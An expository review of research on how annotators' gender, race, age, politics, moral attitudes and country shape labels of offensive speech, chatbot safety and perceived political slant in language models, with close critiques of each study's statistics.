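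In the remaining task, which had correct answers, 459 people read passages and highlighted the words that answered a question, or indicated that the passage contained no answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, people with graduate degrees scored 0.06 higher than those who had only finished high school. Black participants scored 0.09 lower than Asian participants, and Hispanic participants 0.15 lower. Pei and Jurgens link these gaps to unequal schooling in the US. The result shows that groups can differ in how they carry out a task without differing in their opinions, which matters for subjective tasks too.

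Their regressions account for some texts being more offensive than others, but not for some people tending to give higher ratings than others. Suppose a group has 20 members, and two of them rate everything two points higher than the rest. The group's average rises by 0.2 points, about the size of the gap between Black and Asian participants. The regression treats the 100 ratings from those two people as independent, even though they reflect only two people's habits. The reported p-values are therefore too small, and some of the significant gaps may come from a few unusual raters.

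Pei and Jurgens also compared their ratings with the comments' original scores. White participants' average ratings correlated with those scores at 0.66, and Black and Asian participants' at about 0.4. Pei and Jurgens infer that the original annotators were probably mostly white. But the lower figure is no evidence about who the original annotators were, because a difference in the number of raters could account for it. A representative sample supplies about six white raters per comment and only about one Black rater, and an average of six ratings contains less random error than a single rating. Agreement in this task is low (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.29), and a rough calculation predicts a correlation of about 0.42 for a single rater even if all groups had identical views.

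### Safety ratings of chatbot conversations

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) avoided thin coverage by collecting far more ratings of far fewer texts. The texts are conversations of up to five turns in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. In the first part of the dataset, DICES-990, each of the 990 conversations got 60 to 70 ratings from a pool of 173 people in India and the US. In the second, DICES-350, each of 123 people in the US rated all 350 conversations.

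Published rater counts vary because the team later excluded some people for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Removing 13 people from the larger part leaves 160, and removing 19 from the smaller part leaves 104. The released files still include the excluded raters and mark them as unreliable. In DICES-350, the exclusions did not affect all groups equally:

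| Group | Recruited | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 62 | 5 | 57 |
| Men | 61 | 14 | 47 |
| Asian | 26 | 5 | 21 |
| Black | 29 | 6 | 23 |
| Latine | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| Multiracial | 16 | 3 | 13 |
| White | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| Gen Z | 56 | 7 | 49 |
| Millennial | 36 | 8 | 28 |
| Gen X or older | 31 | 4 | 27 |

The team removed 23% of the men but only 8% of the women, so anyone who analyses all 123 raters risks mistaking careless work for a male point of view.

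Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, political content and policy violations. The team counted a rating as unsafe if any answer was "yes". About 33% of the ratings from the 104 people were unsafe, just over 60% were safe and the rest were unsure. Counting any "yes" as unsafe magnifies small differences between people. If a rater says "yes" to each question 2% of the time, independently of the other answers, 28% of their ratings will be unsafe. At 3%, the share is 39%.

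Aroyo and colleagues measured how much raters of the same race agreed with each other. By one reliability coefficient, Latine raters agreed significantly more than others, but by two other measures, including the share of raters who chose the most popular answer, white raters agreed most and multiracial raters least. High agreement may also reflect attentiveness rather than a shared outlook, and the quality checks removed no Latine raters. Agreement within groups does not show whether the groups differ from each other, which other researchers have since examined with statistical reanalyses of these ratings.

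The crowd's majority label differed from a safety expert's label on 34% of the conversations. On 30% of all conversations, the expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe". Replacing experts with a varied crowd would therefore have made this dataset's labels more lenient overall, even if the crowd raised concerns that the experts had missed.

### Men and women

Biester, Sharma and colleagues (2022) report the most thorough null result on gender in *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*. They found that few existing datasets recorded each annotator's gender, and tested four that did. Annotators had judged the emotions in headlines, the similarity and relatedness of word pairs, the sentiment of texts about age, and whether a writer believed a statement (a form of textual inference).

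To test whether men's and women's ratings differed, the team measured the gap between them, then shuffled the gender labels among the annotators up to 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produced a larger gap than the actual gap.

| Task | Men | Women | Texts or pairs | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in headlines (seven scales) | 3 | 3 | 1,000 | 0.28–0.61 |
| Word similarity | 196 | 157 | 498 | 0.053 |
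| Word relatedness | 196 | 157 | 498 | 0.79 |
| Sentiment | 736 | 744 | 14,071 | 0.021 |
| Textual inference | 282 | 211 | 1,200 | 0.76 |

Men and women differed significantly only in their sentiment ratings. Men more often chose "somewhat positive" or "somewhat negative", and women more often chose neutral or the extremes. Even this result is doubtful, because for every task except the headlines, the team looked at the charts before deciding which gap to test, which makes a significant result easier to get. The null results are more convincing for the same reason.

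The team also checked whether women agreed more with other women than with men, and whether men agreed more with other men. None of these comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. The null result for headlines is weak evidence, since there are only ten ways to divide six people into two groups of three. The word pairs provide better evidence, because the team chose some of them for words that men and women tend to associate differently, and still found no clear difference.

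Biester and colleagues warn that their tasks have less to do with identity than hate speech does. Yet Kumar and colleagues found no significant gap between men and women for toxicity, and neither did Pei and Jurgens for offensiveness. In *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators’ Demographic Characteristics*, Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020) found none for personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. They trained 20 classifiers on men's labels and 20 on women's, and the two sets performed about equally well (p = 0.83). Classifiers trained on labels from over-30s did significantly better than those trained on labels from under-30s, but the difference in F1 score was only 0.02 (0.88 versus 0.86). The significance tests also counted classifiers rather than annotators, so training more classifiers could make even a small difference significant.

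Some studies do find gender gaps. Goyal and colleagues cite earlier work on the same collection of Wikipedia comments that found women gave lower toxicity ratings than men, so the gap may depend on the question asked, even when the texts come from the same source. In *P1SCO* (2026), a dataset of labels for the social dimensions of online posts, men assigned more labels than women and chose them in different proportions. The difference in proportions was statistically significant on Reddit and YouTube (p < 0.001) and on Instagram (p = 0.033), but these p-values do not show how large the differences were, because they also depend on the amount of data.

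Non-binary annotators may rate less harshly than men. Pei and Jurgens estimate a gap of 0.24 points on the offensiveness scale, and Kumar and colleagues report a non-significant odds ratio of 0.71. Only 1% of Kumar and colleagues' survey participants were non-binary, so both estimates could change considerably with a larger group.

### Why the results conflict

LGBTQ raters' odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times those of other people in the survey by Kumar and colleagues, but only 1.04 times those of the control pool in the study by Goyal and colleagues. If personal relevance were the main cause, the ratio should be larger in the second study, where a third of the comments mentioned LGBTQ people.

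Differences in training may explain the reversal. Kumar and colleagues asked people how they personally defined "toxic". Goyal and colleagues gave raters a definition and a 50-question screening test that explained each mistake, then selected only the highest scorers. In Röttger and colleagues' terms, the first study's guidelines were closer to descriptive and the second's to prescriptive. Training raters to apply one standard, and rejecting those who don't, should shrink the gaps between groups. The studies also used different comments. Kumar and colleagues included posts from 4chan, while Goyal and colleagues used only news comments, so training may not be the only cause.

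In *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues tested the effect of instructions more directly by having annotators from four demographic backgrounds mark arguments in the same documents under four sets of guidelines. The differences between groups' labels varied widely with the guidelines. A finding such as "older annotators rate differently" is therefore incomplete without the question they answered.

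The largest survey produced one of the null results for gender, so small samples do not explain them. Sample size and statistical method do, however, affect which gaps researchers report as significant. Kumar and colleagues report no significant gender difference with an odds ratio of 0.95, while Goyal and colleagues report a significant LGBTQ difference with a ratio of 1.04. Both differences amount to about one percentage point. Goyal and colleagues had 382,500 ratings, and their regression did not include a separate term for each rater's strictness, so it could make a very small gap look certain.

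The gaps between groups would probably be smaller in a random sample of posts, because it would contain more posts that everybody finds harmless. Kumar and colleagues deliberately included many comments that people were likely to disagree on, and Pei and Jurgens favoured borderline ones.

The results for age are harder to reconcile. In the survey by Kumar and colleagues, people under 35 flagged the most comments. Pei and Jurgens found the highest offensiveness ratings among people in their early sixties. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, found that teenagers and young adults generally labelled less text as hateful than middle-aged and older people did. Kumar and colleagues suggest that young people may recognise attacks better because they know the slang, whereas Giorgi and colleagues suggest that young people have become used to toxic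 language and so notice it less. Because familiarity with online speech can account for either result, it is a weak explanation for both. Researchers could test it by measuring familiarity directly, for example with a short quiz on slang, instead of inferring it from age.

### Matching annotators with targets

An average over all texts can hide a large difference in how people label a few of them. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 comments, 50 of which are about one group. Members of the group flag 35 of those 50, and other people flag 25. Everyone flags the same 285 of the remaining 950. Members then flag 32% of the dataset and others 31%, although the gap on comments about the group is 20 percentage points.

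According to the summary by Goyal and colleagues, *Reconsidering Annotator Disagreement about Racist Language* (Larimore, Kennedy and colleagues, 2021) found that white and non-white annotators rated tweets differently, especially tweets about police brutality, antiracist politics or empowering history. Experience of racism could plausibly change how a person reads remarks on these topics. Goyal and colleagues also note that the dataset was relatively small.

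An annotator's race may affect labels less when the hostility is obvious. PsyPost's *Is psychology getting race wrong?* describes research by the psychologist Martinez in which the aggressiveness of a tweet's language largely explained agreement about whether it was racist. People of different races tended to find the more aggressive tweets more racist, and individual traits partly explained the remaining disagreement. If so, a dataset of open abuse would show smaller racial gaps than one of insinuation.

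Giorgi and colleagues compared many more combinations of annotator and target. They used 135,556 ratings that 8,472 people gave to 39,565 posts, from the public version of Kennedy and colleagues' hate speech dataset. Annotators marked each post as hate, not hate or uncertain. For each group, the team compared members' labels with the labels other people gave to the same posts.

Let H be the number of comparisons in which the member's label is the more hateful one, L the number in which it is the less hateful one, and E the number in which the labels are equal. The study calculates two measures:

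intensity = (H − L) / (H + L)

prevalence = (H + L) / (H + L + E)

If H is 30, L is 10 and E is 60, prevalence is 0.4, because the labels differ in 40 of 100 comparisons. Intensity is (30 − 10) / 40 = 0.5, because members chose the more hateful label in three-quarters of those 40. An intensity of zero would mean that they chose it in half. The paper calls positive values "overestimation", but it has no correct labels to compare with, so the term means only that a group labels more hate than other people do.

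The team first checked whether people label more hate when a post targets their own group. Of 29 comparisons, 16 showed a significant difference, with members labelling more hate in ten and less in six. Most differences had an intensity of no more than 0.25 in either direction. When annotators judged posts about their own group, the difference was strong for transgender people and considerable for older people and Mormons.

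Of all 1,950 pairings of annotator and target, including those where the annotator does not belong to the targeted group, 900 differed significantly. Men generally labelled less hate than other annotators, but they labelled much more when the target was gay people, with an intensity of 0.74. Neither the annotator's gender nor the target alone would predict that reversal. Transgender women labelled more hate than other annotators in posts about gay, lesbian and bisexual people.

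Broad categories can hide such patterns. Annotators who identified as gay generally labelled more hate than others, while those who identified as lesbian labelled less. Transgender women and transgender men also differed from other annotators in opposite directions. Pooling these groups as "LGBTQ" averages over their differences, which may be another reason Goyal and colleagues found such a small gap.

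Giorgi and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons but accepted results as significant at p < 0.1, a looser threshold than the usual 0.05. Their test, like the regressions by Pei and Jurgens, does not account for how strict each annotator is, so a few unusually strict or lenient people could produce a strong result in a small group such as transgender women. Sachdeva and colleagues found that annotators see more hate in comments about their own racial group, but they used ratings from the same project as Giorgi and colleagues, so the two studies support each other less than studies of independent samples would. A firmer test would use a new panel with many members of a few groups, all rating the same posts about their own and other groups.

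## Political views and moral beliefs

*Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues, 2023) reports a pilot in which 117 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged comments about US news. Of these workers, 66% were Democrats, 23% Republicans and 11% independents. Quotas for race and gender would not necessarily have corrected this imbalance, because a pool of annotators can match the population on both and still be politically one-sided.

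Suppose one comment offends 70% of Democrats, 50% of independents and 30% of Republicans, and another offends 30% of Democrats, 50% of independents and 70% of Republicans. In a pool like the pilot's, about 59% of raters would call the first comment offensive and 41% the second. A majority vote would therefore label the comment that offends more Democrats as offensive but not the one that offends more Republicans, although the parties are equally divided over both.

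### Seven attitudes and three kinds of text

*Annotators with Attitudes*, which Sap also led, measured people's beliefs directly instead of inferring them from demographics. In its larger study, 641 US workers rated how offensive and how racist they found the same 15 posts: five with prejudiced remarks about Black people, five in African American English (AAE) and five with swearwords. They then answered questionnaires on seven attitudes and on their background. The table gives the correlation between each attitude, or conservative politics, and a person's average rating. A dash means the team reported no significant correlation.

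| Attitude | Anti-Black posts, offensive | Anti-Black posts, racist | AAE posts, racist | Vulgar posts, offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs (denying racial inequality, resenting minorities) | −0.51 | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Belief that hate speech harms its targets | 0.45 | 0.53 | – | – |
| Belief that offensive speech should be unrestricted | −0.39 | −0.47 | – | – |
| Altruism | 0.38 | 0.44 | – | – |
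| Empathy | 0.29 | 0.29 | – | – |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |
| Belief in one correct English | −0.15 | −0.17 | – | 0.11 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |

Squaring the correlation between an attitude and a rating gives the share of the variation between people that is associated with the attitude. For the offensiveness of anti-Black posts, that share is about 26% for racist beliefs and 14% for politics. Women rated these posts 0.32 standard deviations more offensive than men did, which corresponds to only about 2.5% of the variation in this pool. Black participants rated them 0.30 standard deviations more offensive than white participants did, which corresponds to about 1%. Balancing a pool by race and gender would therefore leave most of the differences in outlook unchanged.

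The correlation with racist beliefs is partly circular. One of the anti-Black posts claims that racism against Black people "isn't that big of a deal", and the questionnaire measures whether people deny racial inequality. Someone who agrees with the post will score high on the scale and see little racism in the post. The result shows that annotators who share a prejudice tend not to flag it, but it doesn't identify a separate belief that causes them to overlook it.

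Conservatives rated anti-Black posts lower than liberals did but vulgar posts higher. A general tolerance of rude speech cannot explain this, because in the threshold model a reader with one high cut-off for everything would flag fewer posts of both kinds. Conservatives must either perceive the two kinds of post differently or use a different cut-off for each.

The team's other study was closer to ordinary annotation. In it, 173 people rated 571 posts, and each post was judged by two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants. Each attitude was measured with a single question. Participants with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, but political leaning did not significantly predict these ratings. Conservatives rated posts in African American English (AAE) as more offensive and more racist. People who thought offensive speech should be unrestricted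 also rated AAE posts as more racist, which is hard to explain as reluctance to flag posts. The largest difference was for AAE posts containing a reclaimed form of the n-word, which conservatives rated as much more racist. The team suggests that some people regard any mention of race as racist, which would fit this result.

In the same paper, the team compared the ratings with scores from Perspective, the toxicity scorer. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with racism ratings from people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those from people low in them, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.056). The team concludes that Perspective underestimates this kind of toxicity much as people high in racist beliefs do. The second correlation may instead be lower because people low in racist beliefs rated nearly all these posts as racist, and so little variation in ratings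 would weaken the correlation with any score.

### Moral identity and misogynistic tweets

Right-leaning annotators do not always flag less abuse of minorities or women than left-leaning annotators. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues had 109 US workers judge tweets, some of them misogynistic, directed at seven authors, journalists and activists. Each worker first marked 15 tweets as hate speech or not, then labelled another 15 as either "not hate speech" or one of five types of hate speech. Right-leaning workers marked 42% of tweets as hate speech in the first round and 68% in the second, while left-leaning workers marked 29% and 45%. Left-leaning workers also agreed more often with labels that the researchers had settled on with a legal expert.

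The team found that two aspects of moral outlook correlated with labelling in opposite directions. People who placed more value on acting by their principles flagged more tweets (a correlation of 0.57) and agreed less with the expert labels (−0.61). People who identified more closely with moral values flagged fewer tweets (−0.31) and agreed more with the expert labels (0.38).

Careless work could explain much of this. Someone who clicks at random will flag about half the tweets in the first round. In the second, five of the six options count as hate speech, so they will flag about 83%. Random clicking also lowers agreement with experts and makes questionnaire scores unreliable. Agreement among the workers was very low (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.15), and the team had only two attention checks to identify careless workers. The political gap may therefore reflect differences in attention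 as well as in opinion.

Hettiachchi and colleagues also interviewed nine other workers. Several said they valued free speech and were reluctant to call a tweet hateful unless it contained a threat or clear hatred. But most put the instructions before their own views, because a client who dislikes the work can refuse to pay. One worker said they would apply a definition of hate speech if the task gave one, and otherwise use their own. This fits the finding by Röttger and colleagues that detailed rules raise agreement. It also means that a small partisan gap in a paid task does not show that the annotators think alike.

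### News about LGBTQ people and vaccines

Later studies recruited annotators by party from the start. In *Hope vs. Hate*, Pofcher, Homan and colleagues (2025) collected labels for 3,750 YouTube comments on LGBTQ+ news from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. One Democrat, one Republican and one independent labelled each comment as positive, negative or neutral towards LGBTQ people, or as irrelevant. Agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.48 between Democrats and independents, 0.41 between Democrats and Republicans, and 0.40 between independents and Republicans. Models trained on each party's labels showed the same pattern.

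Of the 375 participants, 98 identified as LGBTQ+. The kappa between them and the other participants was 0.45, higher than for either pairing that included Republicans. Pofcher and colleagues conclude that political leaning affected disagreement more than sexual orientation did. The kappas are consistent with this, but the differences are modest. Each comment had only one rater from each party, so the team could not measure how much members of the same party agreed with each other.

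That matters because Republicans may disagree among themselves as much as with others. Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, compared agreement within and between parties on two other datasets. One came from the final study by Weerasooriya and colleagues, and the other was a sample of 5,000 comments from the survey by Kumar and colleagues. The figures are reliability coefficients on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha:

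| Group | News comments: within group | News comments: with others | Kumar sample: within group | Kumar sample: with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Republicans | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Independents | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

In both datasets, Republicans agreed slightly less with each other than with everyone else. In the Kumar sample, agreement was 0.29 among Republican women and 0.16 among Republican men. One Republican's label for a comment is therefore a poor measure of the party's view, and some of the low agreement in the LGBTQ+ study may come from disagreement among Republicans.

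Some of its partisan splits may also come from ambiguity. One comment thanks somebody for a story that "highlights how messed up the treatment is for Trans people". The Republican annotator labeled it negative, while the Democrat and the independent labeled it positive. "Treatment" could mean how society behaves towards trans people, which would make the comment supportive, or medical care, which could make it an attack on that care. The annotators may have had different views of trans people or may have read the word differently. Politics could also influence which meaning comes to mind first.

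*Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (Stanley, Datta and colleagues, 2026) used the same recruitment method for a question that might seem just as divisive. Its 201 annotators labeled 2,000 YouTube comments about Covid-19 vaccination, again with one annotator from each party per comment. They recorded who the comment was about (its writer, another specific person or nobody in particular), whether that person was vaccinated, and whether the comment expressed regret about the vaccine.

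The team used a chi-square test to check whether annotators from different parties used the labels in different proportions. Judgements of who the comment was about differed significantly by party (chi-square 22.85, p = 0.0001), but judgements of vaccination (1.69, p = 0.43) and regret (3.15, p = 0.21) did not. Even the significant difference was tiny, with 6,000 ratings giving a Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 to 1, of about 0.04.

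The kappas tell a different story:

| Judgement | Democrats and Republicans | Democrats and independents | Republicans and independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the comment is about | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Vaccinated | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

All pairs of parties agreed about equally well on who the comment was about. Agreement varied most on regret, even though the chi-square test found no difference between parties on that question. The test compares only totals, so if Republicans and independents each see regret in 600 comments, it finds no difference, even if they choose many different comments. The study therefore gives good evidence that no party saw much more regret overall, but weaker evidence that party had no influence on which comments seemed regretful. Stanley and colleagues did not report a test of whether the kappas differed by more than chance.

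### Guessing what opponents find offensive

A developer who has few Republican annotators could ask Democrats to predict Republicans' answers. Weerasooriya and colleagues call such predictions "vicarious offense". After a politically unbalanced pilot, they required at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six independents among the 20 annotators for each comment. The final pool of 753 people judged 2,310 comments on YouTube videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Annotators said whether each comment offended them and predicted how offensive people of the other political identities would find it.

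The team compared the groups' majority answers using Cohen's kappa. The first three rows of the table compare the groups' own reactions, the next four compare predictions with the target group's actual reactions, and the last two compare predictions with each other.

| Comparison | General comments | Abortion | Guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Republicans | 0.34 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Democrats and independents | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
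| Republicans and independents | 0.39 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| Republicans' guesses about Democrats | 0.38 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Independents' guesses about Democrats | 0.46 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Democrats' guesses about Republicans | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Independents' guesses about Republicans | 0.35 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| Republicans' and independents' guesses about Democrats | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Democrats' and independents' guesses about Republicans | 0.49 | 0.01 | −0.04 |

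On general comments, trying to think like an opponent helped very little. Agreement with Republicans' reactions was 0.34 for Democrats' own reactions and 0.37 for their guesses about how Republicans would react. For independents, agreement was slightly lower for their guesses (0.35) than for their own reactions (0.39).

On the abortion comments, Republicans and independents largely agreed on what Democrats would find offensive, with a kappa of 0.57, but their guesses matched Democrats' actual reactions no better than chance. A developer who had recruited no Democrats would have seen consistent predictions and no sign that they were wrong.

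The results for guns are harder to interpret. Political disagreement should produce low kappas between opponents, but kappa is near zero for every pair of groups, including Democrats and independents, who agreed best on general comments. Plainly abusive comments should have produced some agreement. Skewed labels can also keep kappa low, so these figures alone are weak evidence of a deep partisan divide over guns.

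The annotators also said whether each comment should be allowed on social media. Democrats and Republicans each wanted to remove 23% of the general comments they found offensive, and independents wanted to remove 17%. For comments about guns, the shares were 23% for Democrats, 26% for Republicans and 14% for independents. So people can take offence at similar rates and still want different moderation policies, and a platform cannot infer from an "offensive" label that its users want a comment removed.

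### Party cues and crowd coding

Political scientists often ask readers what position a text takes rather than whether it offends them. They use the answers to place parties on a scale from left to right, or from opposing immigration to supporting it. Readers can recognise a policy they disagree with, so their own politics should matter less. However, what they know about the author can influence their answers.

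In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer gave coders statements on immigration from election manifestos, with party labels assigned at random. The labels shifted judgements towards the position the coders associated with the named party. The wording was the same whichever party was named, so the shift came from the coders' expectations.

Asking more people does not necessarily remove the effect of annotators' political views. In *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis* (2016), Benoit and colleagues had online workers code sentences from party manifestos and found that the averaged answers could match those of experts. Averaging works here because workers' random mistakes tend to cancel out. Whether it reduces other kinds of error depends on who the workers are and what they see.

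Let μ be the position a text actually takes, on a numerical scale. Suppose Democrats rate it d points too high on average, Republicans d points too low, and independents correctly. Let s be a shift that affects everyone, for example from seeing the party's name. With many coders, the average rating approaches

μ + s + (p_D − p_R)d

where p_D and p_R are the shares of Democrats and Republicans in the pool. With equal numbers of each, the partisan term disappears. In a pool like the 2023 pilot, p_D − p_R is 0.66 − 0.23 = 0.43, so if d is one point, the average stays 0.43 points too high however many coders take part. The common shift s remains in every pool, because Democrats and Republicans both know what a party stands for. Balancing the coders therefore corrects opposing partisan errors only if these are about equal in size, while hiding the party's name is a better remedy for cues. Hiding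 it may not be enough if the text itself reveals the author.

Labels that match those of experts may still be inaccurate, since experts may share the same expectations. Sirotkina cites work by Benoit and colleagues as evidence that trained coders disagree systematically and that their disagreement affects estimates of parties' positions.

Averaging ratings hides partisan differences when researchers are studying how people react to a text. If Democrats rate a speech +2 and Republicans rate it −2, the average is zero, the same as for a speech that leaves everyone indifferent. The reactions themselves are what the researcher wants to measure, so there is no single true value from which they deviate by error. Sirotkina similarly argues that a single combined label suits factual coding, such as identifying a bill's status, but that researchers should keep the groups' ratings separate for judgements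 of tone or sentiment.

She demonstrates this with images instead of text. She trained a classifier on about 82,000 ratings that 5,575 US adults gave to political images, to predict which groups would view an image more favourably. She then applied it to protest photographs that earlier annotators had scored for violence. It predicted that Republicans and conservatives would rate the images with higher violence scores more favourably than others would. An analyst with only an average sentiment score would miss that division. Because these are predictions and not new ratings, they show where to look for a partisan divide but do not confirm its size.

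Many tasks fall between these two cases. Whether an article seems biased, for example, depends both on the article and on what the reader considers balanced. A sensible check is to average each party's labels separately before combining them. If the averages are close, a single score loses little information. If they differ, the researcher has to decide whether the gap is an error to correct or part of the result.

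### How users perceive slant in chatbots' answers

Measuring the political slant of language models raises the same difficulty, because researchers often score a model's answers to a political questionnaire and must decide in advance which answers count as left or right. In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall instead asked members of the public to judge the answers. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), they collected 180,126 judgements from 10,007 Americans on 24 models and 30 political topics. Participants compared answers head to head without knowing which model had written them, so they could not use a company's reputation as a cue.

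*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people perceived nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also perceived a left-leaning slant in models from seven of the eight companies. People perceived the most slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as much as in Google's, where they perceived the least.

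Democrats and Republicans agreed on the direction of the slant, which is the strongest part of this evidence. If people had simply accused the models of favouring their opponents, Democrats would have seen a slant to the right. The size of the slant is less certain, because it depends on the mix of Democrats and Republicans in the sample. A single score for each model would hide that dependence, so the parties' ratings should appear separately.

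Perceived slant also differs from inaccuracy. When prompted about whether the US should keep the death penalty, an Alibaba model's answer supported abolition based on fairness and the value of human life. It didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and people perceived it as left-leaning. Disagreement on this question is mainly about values, so readers' perceptions are useful evidence of balance. When a question has a clear factual answer, however, people might perceive a correct reply as biased because they dislike it. Hall acknowledges this weakness and says that facts or principles should sometimes outweigh perceptions of slant.

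When the researchers instructed models to take a neutral stance, people found the answers less biased and of higher quality, and were more willing to consider using the model. A Google model's answer on the death penalty, for example, contained strong arguments on both sides and a statement that there was no consensus. Hall warns that neutrality can favour the status quo. An answer that readers of both parties find balanced also gives little information about the range of positions that will appear in a model's answers.

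The ranking of companies can change quickly. In *AI's Political Architecture*, a later post on models released by late summer 2025, Hall reports that people judged xAI's Grok the most left-wing, ahead of the OpenAI models, which had topped the earlier ranking. Even Democrats again saw a left-wing slant in almost all the models. Companies have since released newer models, so a current ranking would need new ratings from members of each party.

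## Country, language and culture

All five people who rated the tweet about German tourists were from the US. Readers in another English-speaking country might judge the same text differently because they miss a local reference, don't know the history that makes a word insulting, or have different norms about swearing or mocking religion. In the threshold model, knowledge changes how severe a text seems to a reader, while norms of politeness mostly change the cut-off. Readers from different countries may also favour higher or lower numbers on a graded scale.

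### The same posts in five countries

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) presents CREHate, a dataset of 1,580 posts. Of these, 980 came from an older, mostly American collection, and 150 each came from Australia, the UK, Singapore and South Africa. The 1,061 annotators came from those four countries and the US. Five people in each country judged every post, and the majority decided that country's label.

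All five countries gave the same label to 56.2% of the posts, and four of the five agreed on another 25.5%. Agreement between pairs of countries ranged from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and the UK.

One disputed post asks why there are trees in Harlem and answers "For free public transit." The joke compares Black people to monkeys, but only readers who know Harlem is a historically Black part of New York will see this. Majorities in every country except South Africa labelled it hate speech. About 77% of the South African annotators were Black, so unfamiliarity with Harlem seems a more likely explanation than tolerance of anti-Black racism. Another post contains an Australian slur for Aboriginal people. Most Australian, British and South African annotators called it hate speech, but most American and Singaporean annotators did not.

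Annotators could also answer "I don't know", and these answers are more direct evidence that local knowledge matters. Australians gave that answer in 14% of their ratings of South African posts but only 5% of their ratings of Australian ones. For British annotators, the figures were 13% for South African posts and 5% for British ones.

A label chosen by a country's annotators can still leave out the views of the people a post is about. One post complains that Malays act "holier than thou". The Australian and British panels labelled it hate speech, but the Singaporean panel did not. Only 5% of the Singaporean annotators were Muslim, and nearly all Malays in Singapore are Muslim, so few of the annotators can have been Malay.

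Lee and colleagues estimated how much disagreement would occur without any national difference by repeatedly drawing two random panels of five from each post's 25 ratings, ignoring country. These mixed panels agreed on 81% of posts on average, compared with 78.8% for the average pair of countries. Nationality therefore adds about two percentage points of disagreement on average, and seven between Singapore and South Africa. The gap is larger than chance would produce, but most of the disagreement between countries would also occur between any two small panels.

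The team also reports that pairs of countries with more distant cultures agreed less (a correlation of −0.66 over ten pairs). However, every large distance on the index they used involves Singapore, so the correlation mainly reflects how Singapore differs from the other four countries.

### Offensiveness ratings from 21 countries

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) covered more of the world, with 4,309 participants from 21 countries in eight regions. Each person rated 40 comments from a set of 4,554 in English, on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". At least three people from every region rated each comment. Earlier annotators had tended to disagree about half of the comments, another 40% mentioned a religion, gender or sexual orientation, and the rest expressed moral sentiments. Participants then filled in a questionnaire on six moral values,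 such as care for others and purity.

In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) found that average offensiveness ratings were highest in the Arab countries (1.19, where 0 is the lowest possible rating) and Latin America (1.13), and lowest in Oceania and the "Sinosphere", a group of East and Southeast Asian countries including China (both 0.80). Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly, and the regional differences remained after separate adjustments for age, gender and social status. However, country and region together accounted for less than 4% of the variation in ratings.

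Half of the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language. Regional differences were somewhat smaller in this half, but still significant. This fits the finding by Röttger and colleagues that a short definition does little to increase agreement among annotators.

One comment asked whether Americans' growing support for abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. Majorities in the Arab, Indian, Latin American and North American groups found it offensive, and majorities in the other four regions did not. Such examples are weak evidence of cultural difference, because as few as three people may have rated the comment in each region. If exactly half of the people in every region found a comment offensive, the majorities in panels of three would still split four regions against four about 27% of the time.

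### Scale use, comprehension and recruitment

Differences in how people use rating scales could explain part of the gap in average ratings between regions. Participants from the Indian, Arab and sub-Saharan African groups made up most of a cluster that agreed strongly with all six kinds of moral statement. People from these regions also gave higher offensiveness ratings than those from North America, Western Europe, Oceania and the Sinosphere. They may hold stronger moral views and take offence more easily, or they may tend to choose high numbers on any questionnaire.

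A habit of choosing high numbers would raise a region's ratings of all comments, so it could not easily explain why regions rank comments differently. Researchers could measure the habit by including comments that people everywhere find about equally offensive. The control questions in D3CODE were all plainly inoffensive, so they show only how people use the bottom of the scale.

Weak comprehension is harder to rule out. Davani and colleagues accepted only people who said they read and wrote English well, and let them answer "I do not understand this message". Participants in North America, Oceania and Western Europe chose this option for about 6% of comments, compared with 2% in the Sinosphere and sub-Saharan Africa. People in mainly English-speaking regions are unlikely to have understood the comments least. They may have been more willing to admit confusion, while others guessed. The team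 removed the "do not understand" answers before comparing regions, but could not remove any guesses.

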